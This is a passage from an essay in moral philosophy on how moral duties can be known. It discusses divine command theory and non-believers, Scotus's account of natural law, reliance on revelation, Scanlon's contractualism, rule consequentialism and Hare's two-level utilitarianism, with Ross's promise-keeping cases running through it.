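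Palmquist and Rudisill defend Abraham on Kant's own principles, arguing that he did not expect Isaac to die. God had promised him descendants through Isaac, who had no children yet. Abraham had pleaded with God for the people of Sodom, but he did not plead for his own son, and he told his servants that he and Isaac would come back. This argument may clear Abraham of intending murder, but it does not show that he knew God had given the order, because his belief in the promise rested on the same kind of experience.

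### People who hear no command

Morriston (2009), in *The moral obligations of reasonable non-believers*, points out that people who do not believe in God have moral obligations and often know that they do, although it is hard to think of them as hearing divine commands. Danaher turns this into a short argument:

1. If duties are God's commands, a person has a duty only if she knows of the command or God has successfully communicated it to her.
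2. Some people reasonably do not believe in God, and God's commands do not reach them.
3. So if duties are God's commands, these people have no duties.

Since such people surely have duties, the argument counts against divine command theory. Step 2 seems plausible for people who grew up where nobody believed in God, and for those who lost their faith while honestly looking for the truth.

Adams accepts something like step 1, because he thinks obligations arise when one person makes a demand of another. He says it is not a nice game if someone incurs guilt by failing to guess another's unspoken wishes. Other philosophers think God's will can create a duty without a command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a spouse who does not help empty the dishwasher and then protests, "You didn't tell me to!" This is a poor excuse, but only because people usually know what their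 spouses want. Someone who tries to work out what a loving God wants without being told has to start from her own ideas about what is good.

Defenders of divine command theory more often reject step 2. On Adams's account, God issues a command by causing a sign, intending it as a command, and making it understandable to its intended audience. The sign does not have to be a voice or a text, and Glenn Peoples, another defender of the theory, suggests that it might be conscience. A person can learn from her conscience that murder is wrong without knowing where her conscience came from. Peoples also quotes Eric D'Arcy's objection from the early 1970s that if acts were wrong only because God forbade them, it would be sheer coincidence if someone who knew nothing of God condemned the same acts. This agreement would not be a coincidence if God gave people their consciences.

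Erik Wielenberg replies that causing someone to believe she has a duty is not the same as commanding her. A hypnotist who makes a man believe that he ought to give to charity has not ordered him to give anything.

The American philosopher C. Stephen Evans answers with an example. A hiker is lost near the border between Iran and Iraq and sees a sign forbidding her to leave the path. She does not know whether Iran, Iraq or a private landowner put it up, but she can reasonably conclude that she ought to stay on the path. Evans thinks a non-believer can likewise recognise a duty without being able to explain why she has it.

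Danaher objects that the hiker knows borders have authorities who put up signs, whereas a non-believer does not think anyone is addressing her through her conscience. He also compares moral duties with organic food. A shopper can see that something is food, but she cannot tell that it is organic unless she learns from a label or some other source how the farmer grew it. He argues that, on divine command theory, a person similarly cannot recognise a *moral* duty unless she knows it came from God.

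The first objection is good, but the second seems too strong. "Organic" means grown in a certain way, whereas Adams holds that believers and non-believers mean the same thing by "duty". People could recognise water long before anyone knew what it was made of, and perhaps they can recognise duties in the same way. But Adams's own view makes this harder to accept. If the idea of a duty includes the idea of a demand that someone has made, it is unclear how a person who thinks nobody has made such a demand could fully understand that she has a duty.

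Danaher also considers whether it is enough for a non-believer to think there is, say, a 10% chance that her conscience comes from God. She should not give a sick friend inessential medicine that has a 10% chance of containing poison, so perhaps she should not risk disobeying God either. But she may think it just as likely that a demon is misleading her. Even if obeying is safer, it does not follow that she knows she has a duty.

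Suppose God does speak to non-believers through conscience. Evans says conscience gives immediate, intuitive knowledge, though it is highly fallible. So a non-believer who consults her conscience about a promise is, from her point of view, relying on an intuition, as Prichard and Ross described. Divine command theory can also explain why such intuitions are often true, since a God who wanted people to know their duties could have given them suitable minds. This would be an advantage over Ross's account, because it would answer the worry that natural selection did not tend to give people true moral beliefs. But the explanation helps only someone who has good reason to believe in such a God. It also gives her no way to decide whose conscience to trust when people as thoughtful as Ross and Sidgwick disagree about promises.

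### Natural law and Scotus on the commandments

Natural law theorists can more easily explain how non-believers know right from wrong. They hold that moral duties depend on human nature, and that anyone can discover the basic ones by reason, without scripture. Medieval philosophers distinguished *synderesis*, the grasp of first principles such as "do good and avoid evil", from *conscience*, the judgement that applies those principles to a particular act. A person can therefore understand the principles and still misjudge an act. Aquinas thought that people also need scripture, partly because human judgement is uncertain and partly because God has given them an eternal purpose that they could not discover for themselves.

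On this view, the basic knowledge comes from self-evidence, not from revelation. We can observe that human children need years of care, but not that parents ought to provide it.

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan philosopher writing around 1300, thought that reason could establish much less. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* explains, he counted a principle as natural law in the strict sense only if it is self-evident from the meanings of its terms or follows from principles that are. One such principle, which even God could not make false, is that if God exists, he is to be loved as God. The first few of the Ten Commandments, which concern God, seem to belong here, but Scotus had doubts about the Sabbath because it is not self-evident that people should worship on Saturday, or even that they should worship at some time or other. The principles that remain are mostly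 prohibitions against hating God, worshipping other gods or treating God with irreverence.

The other commandments, including those against killing and stealing, fit well with these principles but do not follow from them. For example, people could live in peace while owning everything in common, and would then need no rule against theft. So on Scotus's view God was free to command otherwise. God made it a duty to honour one's parents but not one's cousins, and he could have willed both duties or neither. The encyclopedia compares this with God's choosing to create elephants but not unicorns.

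Observation can show us which animals God created but not which duties he chose. If no self-evident principle settles the matter either, people seem to need God to tell them. *Letting Scotus Speak for Himself* (Ingham, 2001) describes Thomas Williams's similar conclusion that, on Scotus's view, natural reason cannot know moral truths without supernatural revelation or an immediate moral intuition.

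Other scholars think this makes Scotus's God too arbitrary, and emphasise how well the commandments fit the necessary principles. But a good fit may not be enough for knowledge. A visitor to a foreign country can work out that it must have a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but she still has to find out which side.

The Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez discussed a more extreme position, which he traced to William of Ockham. As he describes it, natural law consists entirely of God's commands, God could make any bad act good by commanding it, and our reason is a sign of what God wills. Reason would then be a reliable guide only if God had made it one. Nobody could discover that murder is wrong by understanding what murder is, whereas Ross thought people could discover the duty to keep promises by understanding what a promise is.

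### Taking God's word for it

Most believers have never heard a voice as Abraham did. They have read a scripture or listened to a teacher, so they also depend on the people who first reported the message and on those who copied, translated and interpreted it. Even the young Samuel, who hears God directly in the Bible, mistakes the voice for a human one until a priest tells him who is calling.

People can reasonably rely on testimony. Most people know how far away the sun is only because someone told them, but somebody had to measure the distance. Likewise, somebody had to recognise that a command came from God. If Kant was right that the senses cannot establish this, that person had to judge whether the command was worthy of God, which takes some moral knowledge.

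Someone may need only a little moral knowledge of her own to judge whether a scripture is trustworthy. A pupil who can check a few of her teacher's easier sums may reasonably trust him with harder ones. Similarly, someone who finds a scripture wise about cruelty and generosity may trust it on a question where she has no opinion, such as whether to keep a day of rest. If she also has good reason to believe in God, revelation could teach her duties she would never have discovered alone. But revelation is not independent of intuition and testimony, since she needs both to recognise it. A passage praising something she is sure is wrong can also count against a scripture.

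A believer who turns to Psalm 15 to settle Ross's case of the 1,001 units would still have to decide for herself whether the psalm applies. It praises a man who keeps his oath even when it hurts him, which gives her some evidence, if she trusts the psalm, that promises bind people at their own expense. In Ross's case, however, B is the one who loses if the man keeps his promise.

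## Can rules be known through agreement or through their usefulness?

In Ross's case of the 1,001 units, A loses if the man breaks his promise and B loses if he keeps it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a theory on which we can work out what the man owes them by comparing each one's objections to a general principle for such cases. Rule consequentialists would instead compare how well people live when they accept different principles. Both methods use facts we could collect, such as what people lose when others break promises to them.

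### What could each person object to?

Scanlon calls his theory contractualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, it holds that an act is wrong if principles "that no one could reasonably reject" would disallow it. Scanlon now somewhat regrets the name because it suggests that morality depends on an agreement. His theory depends instead on whether people have good enough reasons to reject a principle, even if they never think about it.

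Suppose Ruth has promised to drive Sam to the airport, and a friend then offers her a concert ticket for the same evening. She would enjoy the concert slightly more than Sam would dislike taking the bus. A contractualist could reason as follows:

1. One principle would let Ruth go to the concert: people may break a promise whenever they would gain more than the other person would lose.
2. Someone in Sam's position could object that he could never plan around a promise, because something slightly better might always turn up.
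3. Someone in Ruth's position could object to the opposite principle, because she would sometimes miss things she would enjoy. But she can avoid this burden by not making promises.
4. Sam's objection is stronger, so he can reasonably reject the principle in step 1, and Ruth would be wrong to go.

If we compared only the concert and the bus ride, the comparison would favor Ruth. But Scanlon also counts what it is like to live under a principle, and everyone, including Ruth, has strong reasons to want to give assurances and rely on them.

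In Ross's case, breaking the promise would benefit B, not the promiser. Scanlon thinks people could reject a principle that let promisers break a promise to help a third party whenever the third party would gain more, because it would make assurances meaningless. "Meaningless" seems too strong, since people would still keep many promises, but promises would certainly be less useful. People could also reject a principle with no exceptions, since it would require Morty to leave an injured child by the road to meet his friend on time. The right principle lies between these two, and Scanlon doubts that anyone can say in general how serious the third party's need must be. But unless B is in serious need, the promiser should keep his promise to A, as Ross thought.

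Ross would say that Morty has to weigh two duties. On Scanlon's view, the principle about promises already allows for exceptions, and Morty has to judge whether people could reasonably reject this exception. He can ask how much it would weaken everyone's ability to rely on promises, which gives him more guidance than Ross did.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on facts about people's lives. Researchers could find out how far people plan around promises and what they lose when someone breaks one. They could also check whether people are free to avoid promising. If the only employers in a town required workers to promise never to leave, the workers could not avoid the burden and would have a stronger objection to a strict principle.

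No study could show that Sam's reason is *sufficient* for rejecting a principle. Scanlon distinguishes the strength of a reason from facts such as hours of pain, because an hour's relief may matter more to someone who is worse off. He calls claims about reasons "the bedrock (or perhaps I should say the shifting sand)" on which we have to stand. So contractualists still rely on something like intuitions, but about which reasons are good enough, not directly about which acts are wrong.

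### Does "reasonably" assume what it should explain?

Suppose Sam rejects the principle in step 1 because it permits people to act wrongly. Then we need to know that breaking the promise is wrong before we can use the theory, which makes the theory unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that "because it is wrong" is not an admissible objection. People may object only to how a principle would treat them, and we learn whether an act is wrong by comparing these objections.

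The word "reasonably" may still bring in a moral judgement. Adams (2001) quotes Scanlon's admission in 1998 that reasonableness is "an idea with moral content", which "invites the charge of circularity". Scanlon now argues that the word is not a moral one. For example, it is not a moral criticism to call a man unreasonable for refusing to believe what the evidence clearly supports. The moral content comes from the rules about which reasons count. Each person may appeal only to reasons that come from how a principle would affect her own life, and similar reasons count equally whoever has them. These rules are moral in a broad sense, but they do not mention promises or killing, so the theory does not assume the duties it is meant to explain.

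A case from the British philosopher Derek Parfit further challenges this reply. If Grey gave White one of his organs, Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. Most people think that Grey may refuse, although White seems to have the stronger objection. Scanlon cannot answer that Grey has a right to his organs, because he wants to explain why people have such rights. He argues instead that everyone has a strong reason to want secure control of their own body. A principle that entitled White to the organ would also give him less than it seems to, because he would have to pass it on to anyone who would benefit even more.

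This answer is ingenious, but Scanlon admits that how these reasons balance is much less clear than that Grey may keep his organ. If so, people can hardly have weighed the reasons to learn that he may keep it. Contractualism might still explain why he may, just as a theory of heat can explain why hot stoves burn people, even though people knew that they did before they had the theory.

In another of Scanlon's examples, a technician in a television transmitter room is in great pain, and nobody can help him without interrupting a match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks we should interrupt the match however many people are watching, because a stranger's momentary enjoyment is not relevant to whether we may leave someone in agony. He accepts that which reasons are relevant is broadly a moral question and that this weakens the theory's power to explain, so the critics seem to be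 partly right, at least on this point.

### Choosing rules by their results

Rule consequentialists select rules by how good the results of accepting them would be, and hold that an act is wrong if those rules forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) suggests that George Berkeley was the first rule consequentialist. He wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should guide us when we frame a rule, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

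Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why people who tried to calculate the best act every time would usually do worse than people who followed familiar rules. They often don't know all their options, what each might lead to, or how likely and how good those results would be. Finding out can take more time and effort than it is worth. Someone who spends months comparing two cheap bicycles, and walks to work in the meantime, may lose more than he could gain by picking the better one. People also misjudge in their own favour. Since everyone knows this, nobody would have much confidence in a neighbour who broke promises whenever he had convinced himself that it was for the best.

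To see how experience could test a rule, suppose a village is choosing between "keep your promises except in emergencies" and "break a promise whenever that does more good". Under the second rule, the villagers correctly break 100 promises a year that the first rule would have made them keep, and gain 2 units of good each time. They also wrongly break 30 promises, losing 4 units each time, and distrust makes them give up 50 joint projects worth 3 units each. The second rule therefore does worse than the first by 120 + 150 − 200 = 70 units.

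Researchers could try to estimate how often people misjudge and how many projects they give up. D. H. Hodgson and John Harsanyi have argued that trust would break down in a society of people who calculated like this, while Peter Singer and David Lewis have argued that it would not. Observing real people would probably help more than further argument. But even a clear finding would support the first rule only for someone who already thinks good results make rules binding. Cluelessness about the distant future also affects rules as much as acts.

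### Hare's two levels

Most *act* consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results, also recommend keeping promises as a matter of habit. They think rules help people decide what to do but do not determine what is right. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who published *Moral Thinking* in 1981, made this idea the centre of his theory. At what he called the intuitive level, people follow the simple, firm rules they learned growing up. At the critical level, they ask what would best satisfy everyone's preferences. According to *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare thought critical thinking was necessary in cases such as those where rules conflict or those so unusual that the rules may not suit them. An "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias could think critically all the time, but Hare thought ordinary people should usually stay at the intuitive level.

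Hare can explain why Ross could not give up his belief that promises count apart from their results. A good upbringing makes people reluctant to break promises even when breaking one would do more good, because a habit that disappeared whenever they thought they saw an advantage would be of little use. Hare would therefore accept that Ross had this conviction, but not that it is evidence for a basic duty.

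Hare based the critical level itself on the logic of moral words, not on experience, as the London Review of Books' *Moral Thinking* explains. He thought we could discover this logic by studying how people use the words. On his account, someone who says "I ought to do this" prescribes the same act for any similar situation, including one in which she is the person affected. He thought that she must therefore give other people's preferences as much weight as her own. Lebon's *Hare and moral thinking* (1984) examines in detail how this argument depends on intuitions about language. Ross used the word "ought" competently, and it is hard to believe that he contradicted himself whenever he said that a man ought to keep a promise at some cost to the general good.

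McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed. If so, people will often have to calculate, which will expose them again to the biases the rules were meant to protect them from.

### What if breaking the rule is known to be better?

*On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* describes a 1956 example from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. On a desert island, a man promises a dying companion to give the companion's money to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises that a hospital would do far more good with it. Nobody else knows about the promise. Suppose that the rules with the best results include one about keeping promises to the dying, and that the survivor is correctly certain that breaking this promise would do more good.

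If the rule still binds him, it is hard to see why, because the rule was justified by the good that accepting it does, and here following it does less good than breaking it. Smart thought that obeying in such a case was mere rule-worship. If the rule does not bind him, no promise binds anyone who knows that breaking it would be better. The rule is then only a rule of thumb, and keeping a promise is not right in itself.

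Hare can accept the second alternative, adding that real people should rarely trust such certainty. Rule consequentialists can resist it because they choose rules by the results of people generally accepting them. A rule that let everyone break promises whenever they thought it best would cause the misjudgements and distrust that Hooker describes, so the best set of rules will not contain that exception. But rule consequentialists still have to explain why the survivor should obey the rule when he is not misjudging anything and nobody will trust him less.

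Hooker largely concedes that if rule consequentialists began with an overriding commitment to producing as much good as possible, there would be no good explanation for following a rule when breaking it would do more good. But he denies that they need to begin there. A person's basic commitment can be to act in ways she can defend impartially, and she may think this means following the rules with the best results. She then has no deeper aim that would require her to break them. In *Rule-consequentialism and Internal Consistency* (2007), Hooker defends this approach against Robert Card's argument that it fails.

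Law (1999) accepts that a theory without the commitment to maximising good escapes the original dilemma, but argues that it then becomes difficult to justify. If producing the most good is not the fundamental aim, it is unclear why we should choose rules by how much good they produce. Hooker answers that rule consequentialism fits our considered moral convictions and explains them with few assumptions. When two theories fit those convictions equally well, he regards the simpler one as better, and his one principle for selecting rules is simpler than Ross's list of seven duties.

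This defence is respectable, but it makes the appeal to usefulness depend on moral convictions. Experience may show that a rule about promises has good results. To show that good results make it a moral rule, Hooker appeals to the same sort of convictions that Ross called the data of ethics. One of these is that people should sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good.

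### Are deontologists consequentialists in disguise?

People who argue about ethics online often suspect that deontologists rely on results without admitting it. One commenter on *Deontology for Consequentialists* calls deontology "beginner's ethics" and suggests that people store rules that usually work, because they cannot calculate every result, and then mistake them for axioms. *A confusion about deontology and consequentialism*, a post on the same forum, discusses the opposite complaint, that deontologists issue commands such as "do not kill" and never explain them. Given both complaints, a deontologist seems dogmatic if she gives no reason for keeping promises, and seems to be a consequentialist if she mentions what would happen if nobody kept them.

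But we can ask what would happen if everyone did something, as Kant's borrower does, without predicting that everyone will. Suppose that a lawn will survive as long as nine people in ten stay off it, and nearly everyone does. A woman knows that she will do no damage by walking across it. Someone who asks her "what if everybody did that?" is objecting that she is taking advantage of other people's restraint. A person who cared only about the effects of her walk could ignore this objection. *Deontology for Consequentialists* points out that a deontologist can consider what would happen if others acted similarly, since that is not something that happens after the act.

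Scanlon adds that we should imagine everyone accepting a *reason* for acting, not everyone doing the same thing. If everybody drove through Harvard Square at five o'clock every Wednesday morning, there would be a traffic jam. But if everybody just thought that convenience was a good enough reason to drive there then, few people would go and there would be no problem. This distinction also helps with Kant's universal-law test, which seemed to forbid shopping early to avoid the crowds. Scanlon's own test differs from Kant's because it asks whether people have sufficient reason to reject a principle, not whether someone can will it without contradiction.

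The suspicion is more plausible as a claim about psychology, that people believe in a duty to keep promises only because keeping them is usually useful. A deontologist can test herself by imagining a case like Ross's two dying men, where keeping the promise will do nothing for public trust. If she no longer feels bound by the promise, she was probably relying on results. If she still does, her critic can say, as Hare would, that her conviction is a leftover habit, but he needs a separate argument that the habit is misleading.

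It may also be consequentialists who are imitating deontologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on deontological ethics describes the move from judging acts to judging rules as an attempt to mimic what is plausible in deontology. Parfit argued that the best versions of Kant's theory, contractualism and rule consequentialism all forbid the same acts. To reach this result, he had to let people reject a principle because it makes the world worse, even if no individual has a strong enough complaint against it. Many contractualists would say this abandons their theory. Even if Parfit was right, the three theories would still disagree about why acts are wrong, as a deontological theory and its consequentialist doppelganger do.

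### How much of the duty remains?

The theories give different accounts of what the survivor of the desert island owes his dead companion:

| View | Does the promise bind him? | What would help to settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ross | It always counts, but the hospital's need may outweigh it | Judging which duty is weightier |
| Scanlon | Yes, unless people could reasonably reject a principle that makes it bind | Why people want such promises to bind, and how badly others need the money |
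| Hooker | Yes, if the rules with the best results require him to keep it | How people would live if they accepted different rules |
| Hare | He should normally feel bound, but breaking it is right if it really is better | Everyone's preferences |

Scanlon admits that his answer may be unclear in such cases. He and Hooker still preserve much of ordinary deontology, because on their views an act can be wrong even if it would do more good than any alternative. Hare preserves the habits and feelings of a deontologist, but not the claim that they are correct when they conflict with the best result.

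None of them keeps Ross's claim that a promise counts simply because of what a promise is, in any universe that contains moral agents. If people never grew suspicious and never misjudged in their own favour, the rules with the best results might well let them break promises for small gains. Scanlon's principle might also change if people had much less need to rely on one another. Evidence can be relevant to these duties because they depend partly on what human beings are like.

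Contractualism comes closest to treating acts as intrinsically wrong in cases of cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, for a contractualist, causing suffering for no reason is "always intrinsically wrong", because the victim always has grounds to reject a principle that permits it. Prichard would probably have replied that the victim has these grounds only because of what the torturer is doing to her, and that anyone who understands what the torturer is doing can already see that it is wrong.
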